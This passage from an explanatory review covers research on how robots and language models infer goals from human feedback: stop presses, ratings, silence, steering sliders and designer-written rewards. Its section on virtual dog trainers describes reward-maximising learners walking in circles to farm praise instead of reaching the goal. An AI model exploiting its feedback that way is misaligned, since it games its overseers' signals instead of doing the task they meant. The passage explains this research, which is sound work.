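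This is consistent with the peanut example. A shopper who never saw the cheap pack behaves very differently from one who compared both, so the divergence is large and the bound permits a large error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report a similar result in *Human irrationality*. When a person had some other bias, a robot that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational drew much worse conclusions than one that knew the bias. In one example, a person who sees no more than four steps ahead settles for a poor reward nearby, and the robot concludes that the better one further away can't be much better.

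Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single reward function, so they set aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Together, the results support inference when the designer has a good model of the operator, and caution when that model might be wrong about something basic, like which buttons the operator knows about.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot can sometimes detect that kind of error for itself. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks which goal on the list best explains the signal and never whether any of them explains it well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, get an answer to the second question out of β. Instead of fixing how reliably the person chooses, the robot infers β together with the goal θ:

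P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β).

A goal is probably right if the person looks careful under it and careless under the rest. If they look careless under every goal, their actual goal is probably not among those the robot is considering. The robot can flag this when the most likely β falls below some threshold for every goal θ.

A single stop press can't show that the operator's reason is missing from the robot's list, because some goal on the list always explains it, but several presses can. Suppose the robot considers only two complaints, about rugs and about speed, and its operator presses stop six times. Three presses come on a rug and three elsewhere, and half of the six come at high speed and half at low. If the rug were the problem, each press on a rug would have probability 0.88 and each press elsewhere 0.12, which makes about 0.0012 for all six. The speed complaint gives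 the same result. An operator who pressed at random would produce the same six presses with probability 0.016, about thirteen times higher. Since operators seldom press at random, the robot should suspect a reason that isn't on its list, perhaps the noise it makes outside meeting rooms.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm that carried a cup across a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low under every goal. But from a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred the wrong goal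 with high confidence. More varied demonstrations lowered its confidence again.

In a second study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. The robot judged whether each push made sense by how efficient it was. A push straight down is a good way to bring a cup nearer the table, but a sideways twist that lowers it slightly is a poor one, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. When people corrected something outside its list, it had significantly lower regret than a robot that learned from every push. When they corrected something on the list, the two did about equally well. People noticed that it learned fewer unwanted lessons, but they didn't find it any better at doing the task as they wanted. This makes sense, because learning less from a push doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

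The method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. It also gets weaker as the list of goals gets longer, because a long list nearly always contains a goal that fits.

### Acting while unsure

A robot that can't settle on one goal still has to do something once its operator resets it. It can keep all the candidates and look for an action that is tolerable under each. Suppose the robot has three ways to go on after the press on the rug, with these invented losses in points under each explanation (its probability is in brackets):

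| Next action | Rug (46.5%) | Speed (27.9%) | Wrong room (18.6%) | Slip (7.0%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Go round the rug, slowly | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Wait beside the rug | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |

If the robot had acted on the rug explanation alone, it might have gone round at full speed and annoyed an operator who minded the speed. Going round slowly satisfies both of the leading explanations, so the robot doesn't have to choose between them. Bobu and colleagues describe one option, minimising the average loss over all the goals, which here means going round slowly. A stricter robot would avoid any action that is very bad under any candidate goal, so it would wait. The two actions have nearly the same average loss, but going round slowly has a nearly one-in-five chance of delivering the parcel to the wrong room, while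 waiting never loses more than 3 points.

The strict rule also has a drawback. As the list of goals grows, fewer actions suit all of them, and a robot that tries to avoid every possible objection will stay beside the rug.

### Choosing a question

Waiting makes more sense if the robot uses the time to ask. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question with the largest *expected information gain*. This is the mutual information between the goal and the signal again, with the answer to a question as the signal. For a question *Q* with answer *q* and unknown goal θ, it is

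I(θ; *q* | *Q*) = H(*q* | *Q*) − E[H(*q* | θ, *Q*)].

The first term is how unsure the robot is of the answer, and the second is how unsure the operator would be, averaged over the goals they might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the operator knows but the robot doesn't.

For the press on the rug, asking "Was it the rug?" gives the robot 1.00 bit of information if the operator always answers correctly. "Was it the speed?" gives 0.85 bits, and "Did you press by accident?" gives only 0.37, because the robot is already fairly sure they didn't. If the operator answers the rug question wrong one time in ten, it gives only 0.53 bits.

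The second term matters because an older method, *volume removal*, leaves it out. That method chooses questions whose answers would eliminate as many candidate goals as possible. To find a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, it may ask whether the operator would like 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half but which nobody can answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under volume removal, whereas its information gain is zero.

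Fifteen people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot, with half the questions from each method. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks where they compared the results, they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. In simulations, allowing the answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers.

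Each question also interrupts somebody. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost *c*(*Q*) from the gain and ask the question with the largest

I(θ; *q* | *Q*) − *c*(*Q*).

The robot should stop asking when every question's expected information gain is smaller than the penalty for interrupting the operator. Stopping is then provably optimal, because later questions can't be expected to gain more than the best one available now. If the penalty is 0.6 bits while the operator is standing next to the robot, the rug question is worth asking. If the operator has gone into a meeting and the penalty is 2 bits, no question is worth asking, since knowing the exact reason for the press would gain only 1.75 bits. The designer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's attention is worth, because the theory doesn't set that value.

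Choosing the question that gains the most bits can also be a mistake. "Is this the wrong room?" gains only 0.69 bits, less than the rug question. But the robot in the table above would go round slowly whether the problem was the rug or the speed, so telling those two apart would hardly change what it does, while learning whether it is in the wrong room would change it a lot. The rug question reduces the average loss from 1.9 points to 1.1, and the room question reduces it to 0.4. If interrupting the operator adds 1 point of loss, only the room question is worth asking.

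A robot that asks questions still needs a model of the operator. To know which questions are easy, it has to predict how people will answer them, and Bıyık and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by the accuracy of that prediction. A robot that picks its questions from a list of goals also can't ask about a goal missing from the list. "What was wrong?" is harder to score, but it is the only one of these questions that would let the operator answer that there was a cable under the rug.

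## What people mean when they reward, punish or stay silent

An operator in a meeting can't answer questions, so the robot has to rely on the ratings it already has. Interpretations differ on whether those ratings are amounts to collect, comparisons with what the operator expected, or signs for the robot to interpret. Researchers have tested what people actually mean by their ratings, mostly by asking them to train virtual dogs.

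### The dog that never goes home

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which it matters how the learner interprets feedback. A dog stands in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden. The dog should walk home along the path (up, up, right, right) and stay out of the garden.

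They compare two learners. A *reward maximiser* treats feedback as reward and tries to maximise its total over time, with later feedback discounted by γ. An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence of the behaviour the teacher has in mind. It considers every possible target, meaning a complete rule for which way to go from each square. It expects praise for moves that match the teacher's target and punishment for moves that don't, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the target after each piece of feedback.

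Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. An action-signalling dog learns the way home, but a reward maximiser earns more by walking in circles. It walks up, up and right for 3 points, cuts down through the garden for −2, and steps back onto the path at the start for another +1, because leaving the garden is correct. Each lap earns 2 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 34 points, compared with 3.9 for going straight home.

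This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of moves that brings the learner back to where it began with a net gain in reward. The robot that endlessly stepped forward and back to collect its operator's ratings was in one too. A teacher can prevent the cycle by rewarding the dog only for reaching the house, or by making the penalty for the garden larger than the reward for the path. A teacher who meant the feedback as an incentive should do one of these things, at least once the dog starts going in circles, but one who meant it as a comment on each move has no reason to.

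In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs each make one move, together covering every possible move on the grid. They responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they judged which sequences of feedback a dog would like. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and two praises than nothing. By their own judgement of what dogs like, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. The lap through the garden earned 1.20 points on average. Ho and colleagues calculated that a reward maximiser with γ = 0.99 would end up in a cycle under the feedback of 38 of the 39.

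Scolding and praise are words, so a scale that includes them might invite people to communicate. To check this, Ho and colleagues gave another 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 more a scale with only verbal feedback. The feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group contained at least one cycle. The researchers detected no difference between the groups on this or any other comparison.

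One cluster of 15 people roughly labelled moves as correct or incorrect. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being in a permissible place, so it earned praise on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Only five of them had left the house out when describing the goal beforehand, so most had understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. Their feedback creates even more rewarding cycles, because the dog can earn praise by pacing up and down the path. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), measured similarity differently and got clusters of 17 and 17, so the exact sizes don't mean much. In that analysis, only one person's feedback looked like a set of incentives.

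The teachers in the second cluster are hard for a delivery robot to interpret. A thumbs-up in the corridor might mean "you turned the right way" or only "you're allowed to be here", and these teachers split almost evenly between the two meanings.

People also mostly used the continuous slider as a five-point rating, so it carried less information than its design allowed. Responses fell within 0.05 of one of the five marked points 79% of the time, although those bands cover only a fifth of the scale. A robot that treats 0.52 as stronger praise than 0.48 is therefore probably responding to noise.

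### When the learner takes advantage

Ho and colleagues tested whether people start with generous praise and remove it once the dog has learned. They had 37 people train one dog over eight "game days". The participants believed they were teaching the dog, but it improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. On the last day it walked the lap through the garden and still earned 0.67 points on average. According to the earlier paper, 24 of the 37 gave it more reward than punishment.

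In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the lap. The lap then earned 0.19 points, too close to zero to count as a net gain. Rewards for correct moves had fallen steadily but were still 0.43, a little below the mark for "praise". So people do wean a learner off rewards, though slowly, and this is the best evidence in the paper for the incentive view. Ho and colleagues tested only this one cycle, and a dog pacing up and down the path might still have made a net gain.

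The three most informative experiments used dogs that actually learned. In each experiment, each of 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward in different ways, and two were action-signalling learners. People taught all six to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the action-signalling learners into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise. The more capable maximisers, which planned ahead using a map of the grid, generally did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the cycles.

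The teachers could have fixed this by rewarding only arrival at the goal and punishing mistakes, which trained all six algorithms successfully in simulations. But they didn't cut their rewards any faster for a dog that was exploiting them, and in one experiment they gave the planning dogs slightly more reward. The pattern was the same when the dogs made no random moves, and when the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on the carpet.

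The participants were recruited online for small payments, worked on a nine-square grid, and knew the dogs and Alex weren't real. They might have noticed the problem sooner with a real puppy in a real flowerbed. The grid was also designed so that the natural way of commenting would create a cycle. The experiments show that people fall into cycles when a task allows them, but the difference would not have been visible in a task without cycles.

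### Literal, but short-sighted

The results are stronger evidence against adding ratings up than against taking them literally. TAMER considers only the next rating, so it wouldn't get stuck in any of these cycles. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that one version of the action-signalling learner, which keeps an average of the feedback for each move, is mathematically the same as a reward maximiser with γ = 0. The two learners in the dog experiments therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give to later feedback.

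Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train dogs in a corridor four squares long, with the house at one end. The dog started next to its door and had to learn to go home from every square, so the teacher first had to drive it away from the house and then undo that lesson. An ideal teacher who knows the dog's settings needs about 11 steps on average, however much the dog values the future. People did better with dogs that cared little about the future and changed their behaviour quickly after feedback. Since an ideal teacher would find all the dogs equally easy, the difference presumably comes from what people expect of a learner.

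Ho and colleagues point out that a short-sighted robot, which looks only at immediate feedback, cannot usefully generalise to later actions. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give an example of what can happen when feedback ends. Allen's mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen goes on writing that way. If he had only been collecting praise, we would expect him to stop, just as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. An operator who rates a new robot for a week and then loses interest would presumably like it to behave as Allen did.

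So far the evidence favours treating a rating as a sign. It less strongly supports the full communicative reading, in which the operator picks a signal by working out what the robot will infer from it. The action-signalling learner is built only on the assumption that people praise what is correct. Milli and Dragan found that real teachers depart from the teaching model, which is a reason not to assume more.

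### Better than usual

The falling rewards suggest that people rate a learner partly against its own past. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They told people that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing green squares. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each person watched two runs of the behaviour they had been told to expect. In the third run, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

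| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen worse behavior praised the same step that the others punished. TAMER cannot account for this, because it assumes that an action deserves the same rating regardless of how the robot has been behaving.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

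*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

As before, *Q* is an action's total future reward if the learner then carries on as usual, and *V*(*s*) is the average of *Q* over the learner's usual choice of actions. Suppose that, for the delivery robot, crossing the rug fast is worth 2 points, crossing it slowly 6, and going round it 10.

| What the robot usually does | *V* | Advantage of crossing slowly | Advantage of going round |
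|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses fast | 2 | +4 | +8 |
| Crosses fast half the time, goes round half the time | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Goes round | 10 | −4 | 0 |

An operator who is used to fast crossings praises a slow one at first, later says nothing about it, and finally complains. The operator also praises going round less as it becomes normal, and eventually stops. A robot that treated each rating as a fixed fact about the action would infer that its operator kept changing their mind.

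Their algorithm, COACH (short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), puts the feedback *f* where a standard learning rule would put the advantage:

θ ← θ + α *f* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π and α is a small step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback really is the advantage, the policy settles where no small change would improve it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also credits earlier actions. Its proof uses the fact that the advantage averages to zero over whatever the learner usually does. A dog that had settled into walking in circles would therefore earn nothing by it.

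Real feedback only partly fits the formula. People whose dog had been alright all along should have given zero, since it was doing what it always did, but they punished it. In the longer dog experiment, people still gave 0.43 after seven perfect days, when the advantage of a correct move was zero. People teaching the reward-maximising dogs kept rewarding them while they went in circles. People seem to compare an action with both the learner's usual behaviour and the behaviour they are trying to teach, but nobody has measured well how much weight they give each. They can at least judge the usual behaviour, since in the dog experiments their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of more than 0.9 with its true ability.

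On a real robot, the two assumptions led to different results. A trainer used a games controller to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once for staying. TAMER had learned to expect more than one reward for staying still, so the single reward lowered its estimate of that action's value. COACH can't make this mistake, because any reward strengthens the action. But the trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew how both algorithms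 worked and used methods that suited COACH, so this was more a demonstration of what can go wrong than a fair comparison.

COACH needs little information from each press, but the timing has to be handled carefully. In the later version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), feedback is only −1, 0 or 1 and sets just the direction of the change to the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues matched each press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds before, while a delay of just over a second suited the trainers in the 2019 paper.

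### What silence means

COACH and TAMER both learn nothing when the operator gives no feedback. That is safe, but it wastes information if the operator has regular habits. For example, if a dog trainer rewards good behavior with treats and never punishes, a withheld treat means the dog probably did something wrong.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model this with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ if they think the action was right and μ₋ if they think it was wrong. So

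P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

A trainer who mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, stays silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that it acted correctly, silence should lower that probability to 14%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped and silence raises the probability to 86%.

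Loftin and colleagues counted how often each habit occurred. Their trainers taught an animated character, usually a dog, to run towards objects that appeared at the edge of the screen. Some trainers were volunteers from a university and online groups for dog trainers, and others came from a paid crowdwork site. The last column shows the results of the formula above, with 0.1 and 0.9 as the low and high values of μ.

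| Trainer's habit | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions | Chance the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) | 50% |
| Mostly rewards | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 86% |
| Seldom does either | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) | 50% |

Almost none of these trainers used silence to mean that all was well, though that is probably the most natural way to interpret it. Volunteers and paid workers also differed so much that nobody should apply the percentages to another group. In one of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards, which is common practice in dog training. Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference between people training a character that looked like a dog and people training one that looked like a robot, which is some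 reassurance about applying the other dog experiments to machines.

All of these trainers could both reward and punish. A control panel that offers only one of these options determines the operator's habit, so the habit is in doubt only when both are available. An operator with only a stop button can punish but not reward, so silence can mean approval but never a withheld reward. The reverse is true for users of a chatbot that offers a heart but no thumbs-down.

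A robot can learn what a trainer's silence means. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the robot can count how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions. Loftin and colleagues built a learner that does this and compared it with one that ignored silence. With real trainers, it had learned the whole task by the end of 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the learner that ignored silence. Many of the trainers mostly gave rewards, so there was a lot of silence to learn from.

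In a larger simulated task, a 15-by-15 grid with 48 possible goals, a wrong assumption about silence could slow learning or make it fail. With a simulated trainer who mostly rewarded, a learner that worked out the trainer's habit needed 69 steps on average to identify the goal, and one that ignored silence needed 153. A learner that took silence as approval failed in most runs, because it treated every unrewarded mistake as a success. With a trainer who mostly punished, the learner that worked out the habit needed only 15 explicit signals. With a trainer who both rewarded and punished, ignoring silence made almost no difference (47 steps instead of 44).

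A sensible default is therefore to ignore silence rather than guess what it means. Even a correct estimate can go out of date. In the first volunteer study, trainers changed their habit partway through about 15% of sessions, most often by starting to punish mistakes they had previously let pass. One trainer explained that they allowed mistakes while the dog was new and started punishing them once it had learned.

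### An operator who may not be watching

The trainers in these experiments knew that they were teaching and had nothing else to do. In the dog experiments, they couldn't continue without giving a response. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which trained an agent from people's facial reactions, notes the same limit in its data. Its observers focused on the agent, whereas people in the real world are often busy with their own tasks.

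An operator who isn't looking is silent whatever the robot does. If *w* is the probability that they are watching, the figures for a trainer who mostly rewards become

P(silence | right) = (1 − *w*) + 0.14*w*

P(silence | wrong) = (1 − *w*) + 0.86*w*.

| Chance that the operator is watching | Chance the action was wrong, after silence (from even odds) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 86% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 50% | 62% |
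| 10% | 52% |

For an operator who mostly punishes, the right-hand column gives the chance that the action was *right*.

Collecting more weak evidence doesn't always make up for its weakness. Suppose this second kind of operator is watching 10% of the time, and the robot crosses the rug twenty times without getting a response. If the operator's attention came and went independently at each crossing, the robot could put the chance that the rug is fine at 82%. But people tend to be present or away for long stretches. If the operator was either there for all twenty crossings or away for all of them, the chance is only 50.1%. In that case, the robot should be more than 99% sure that nobody was there, because even a satisfied operator who was watching would probably have reacted at least once.

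This is why it mattered that the operator had watched the robot cross the same rug every day for a month. Without that detail, the month of silence would have justified almost no change in the prior. The log often contains a clue about attention, though, because any press shows that somebody was there at the time. If the robot can be 90% sure that an operator who gave it a thumbs-up ten seconds ago is still looking, their silence about its next move is worth interpreting, but an hour after the thumbs-up it probably isn't.

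## Whether a knob setting is a specification or a clue

Suppose the operator of a delivery robot turns its speed knob from 5 to 7. They may want exactly 7, because they worked out that the robot will then reach reception before the courier leaves. They may only want it to go faster, and would have been just as happy with 6 or 8. Or they may want to fix late deliveries that are caused by the robot waiting too long at doors, and the speed knob is the only control they have.

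In the corridor where the operator turned the knob, the robot can run at 7 in all three cases. But if it later slows to 6 on a wet ramp, the operator who only wanted more speed probably won't mind, while the one with a courier to catch might. The third operator will still have late deliveries and may well turn the knob to 9 tomorrow.

A robot that treats a knob setting as a specification only has to match the number, while one that treats it as a clue also has to consider what the operator was trying to achieve and where they expected the robot to be.

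### A number needs a scale

Speed is easy to specify because it has a unit. An engineer can make 7 mean 0.7 metres per second and check it with a stopwatch. "Formality 7" on a language model has no unit, and neither does the internal number that the slider usually controls.

Many of these sliders use *activation steering*. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The steering software adds a second list, chosen because it separates, say, extraverted writing from introverted writing:

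*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the original list, *v* is the added one, and the slider sets the coefficient α. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, built such sliders for five personality traits. They tested three traits separately by having another model score the steered model's answers to a personality questionnaire, and the scores rose steadily with α. An operator who wants more of a trait can therefore raise α, but can't tell from this result which α will give a particular amount.

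The sliders also need limits, because strong steering ruins the text. Hoppe and colleagues set the maximum so that perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, rose by no more than 50% and scores on standard tests fell by no more than 25%. Simply combining several sliders produced gibberish, because each *v* came from the unsteered model and no longer fitted once another slider had shifted the activations. The researchers reduced this interference by training each new *v* partly on activations that the earlier sliders had shifted.

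To give a slider a behavioural scale, somebody has to measure what each setting does. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, did this for seven traits, including humour, apathy and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user). Their control shifts the activations with a small trained network instead of a fixed *v*, but it too has a strength setting with no meaning of its own. They calibrated it like this:

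1. Try a range of strengths. At each one, have the model answer ten questions ten times each.
2. Have another model score every answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and take the average.
3. Fit a curve through the averages that never goes down as the strength rises.
4. When a user requests a score of 60, read the curve backwards and use the lowest strength that reaches 60.

For example, if the average score is 50 at a strength of 1.0 and 70 at a strength of 1.5, a request for a score of 60 is set to a strength of 1.25. Jin and colleagues then requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for every trait, or 28 requests per model, and tested the results on ten new questions.

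| Model | Requests within the calibrated range | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 |

The requests were 20 points apart, so errors of this size usually leave neighbouring settings distinct. On Qwen, the four requests for sycophancy produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Gemma's low error covers only half of the requests, so it doesn't show that Gemma was the easiest to control. The gaps in coverage arise partly because the control can only add a trait, so it can't bring a score below the model's normal level.

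The calibration also shows that a raw strength value means little on its own. A sycophancy score of 40 required a strength of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen control further, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. A saved strength of 1.49 would then no longer produce a score of 60, but an operator who had saved the score instead could keep it, as long as somebody measured the curve again.

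Even "60" is only an average over many questions and answers, so any single answer may miss it. The scale also depends on the questions used to make it. When Jin and colleagues requested a score of 20 for hallucination (confidently making things up) on Llama, answers to new questions averaged 38. They tested only short answers, so the scale may not hold in a long conversation.

### Where the slider acts

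A simpler way to build a slider is to write its value into the prompt, for instance by telling the model how formal to be "on a scale from 0 to 10". The model then has to interpret the number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, compared this with a slider that acts while the model is choosing each word. Their software calculates how likely each possible next word is with and without a phrase such as "in a friendly tone", and the slider multiplies the difference:

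log *p*(word) = log *p*(word without the phrase) + λ × [log *p*(word with the phrase) − log *p*(word without the phrase)],

after which the probabilities need rescaling to add up to one. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its ordinary effect. Suppose that "Hey" has a 1% chance of opening an email without the phrase and a 4% chance with it. Before rescaling, λ = 0.5 gives it 2% and λ = 2 gives it 16%.

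Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 writing prompts and had another model rate the strength of each style from 1 to 7. Ideally, one step on the slider would change the rating by one point. The average change was 0.61 points with their method and 0.32 when the number was only in the prompt, so moving from 2 to 6 changed the rating by about 2.4 or 1.3 points instead of 4. I would trust the ranking of the two methods more than the exact slopes, because the test covered a wider range of λ than the finished slider offers and the model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Neither method produces the style strength shown on the slider, though calibration like Jin and colleagues' could presumably correct much of the error.

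Twelve people then used the sliders, along with menus and switches, to reproduce texts with a given tone, length and format. They met an average of 3.61 of the four criteria, compared with 3.31 when they could only type instructions. When typing, one participant wanted a text cut to about half its length, but the model cut it to a fifth. The sliders also took some learning. For a quality like "professional", another participant had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is" before they could interpret the middle settings.

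A system that treats settings as evidence could easily misread a user who is just testing the control. Someone who moves a slider from 4 to 7 and back to 5 within a minute was probably finding out what 7 does, rather than wanting 7 and then changing their mind. The setting they leave in place is much better evidence of what they want, although people often just pick a marked point on the scale.

Settings also depend on which sliders exist. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) lets the software choose them. It writes several versions of a text, finds the main ways in which their activations differ, has another model name those differences, and offers them as sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu call these "interface hypotheses", since a label may be wrong or irrelevant to the writer. The 16 participants in their study found the suggested sliders useful and reported less effort than with prompts alone,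 yet 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. Before the sliders appeared, a log would have contained no sign that these writers cared about those qualities. Similarly, if a robot has no control for how long it waits at doors, a log of its settings will contain no sign that its operator cares about the wait.

### What the designer had in mind

A designer who writes a reward function sets several knobs at once, one for each weight. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat even these weights as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers usually choose weights by imagining or testing particular situations and checking that the robot behaves well in them. The weights are therefore informative about what the designer wants in those situations, but may be meaningless elsewhere.

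In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and for keeping off the grass. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function therefore has no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight into it.

Write *w*\* for the weights that would express what Alice really wants and *w̃* for the ones she wrote down. The robot assumes that she was likely to write *w̃* if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she was designing for:

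P(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(β E[*w*\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is the trajectory the robot would follow in that training environment if given *w̃*, and φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as the number of steps on grass. This is the exponential choice model again, with the designer choosing among reward functions. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over *w*\*.

Suppose the training environment offers a six-step route on dirt and a three-step shortcut on grass, and each step loses 1 point. Alice can give the robot weights that make it avoid grass or weights that make it ignore grass. If she thinks each step on grass should lose 2 more points, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −9. With β = 1, she writes the grass-avoiding weights with probability 0.95. If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut is worth −3, and she writes the grass-avoiding weights with probability 0.05. Seeing those weights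 therefore multiplies the odds that she minds grass by about twenty.

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. The training environment had no lava, so no choice of weights could have led the robot across it, and Alice was just as likely to write the weights she did whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay the same as its prior, even though the weight of zero seems to mean that lava is harmless.

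The robot can apply this reasoning to goals that no available setting could express. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the set of possible true goals to differ from the set of reward functions the designer could have written. The settings of three knobs can therefore be evidence about a goal with thirty parts, if the robot has a usable prior over those parts.

### Planning for the worst goal

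Uncertainty about lava helps only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose crossing one square of lava would save the robot four steps, and the robot thinks the square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| What the lava is worth | Crossing it, compared with going round |
|---|---|
| −10 | −6 |
| 0 | +4 |
| +10 | +14 |
| Average | +4 |
| Worst case | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, because good and bad possibilities cancel out and leave it with the same zero that Alice wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights from its posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

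ξ\* = argmax over ξ of [min over sampled *w* of *w* · φ(ξ)].

The robot now goes round. A stricter version got better results. It finds the worst weights separately for every step, so a single set of sampled weights doesn't have to capture the danger of every kind of terrain at once.

The worst-case rule needs a reference point, because a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another. A robot that scores routes relative to standing still will move only when some route beats standing still under every sampled goal. If it instead scores them relative to its typical behaviour in training, it will look for a route that resembles the ones it took there. Using training behaviour worked best in the tests, where the new maps were much like the old ones with some lava added. On a very different map, there might be no route like those from training, and standing still could be the better default.

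Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used randomly generated maps and counted how often the robot ended up on lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. With a sensor for each kind of terrain, a robot that treated the reward function as a clue reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took it literally often did not. The first robot also did better in a second test, which used two sets of sensors that had always agreed in training. Lava registered as grass on one set and as the target on the other. The robot went to the real target, where both sets agreed.

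In the harder tests, the robot had no lava sensor, only raw measurements. It still avoided most of the lava when the designer's reward was a simple function of those measurements. When the designer had first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could reason about it. All the designers were simulated, and they made only the kind of mistake the method assumes. The robot must also be told which environment the designer had in mind, which real designers rarely write down.

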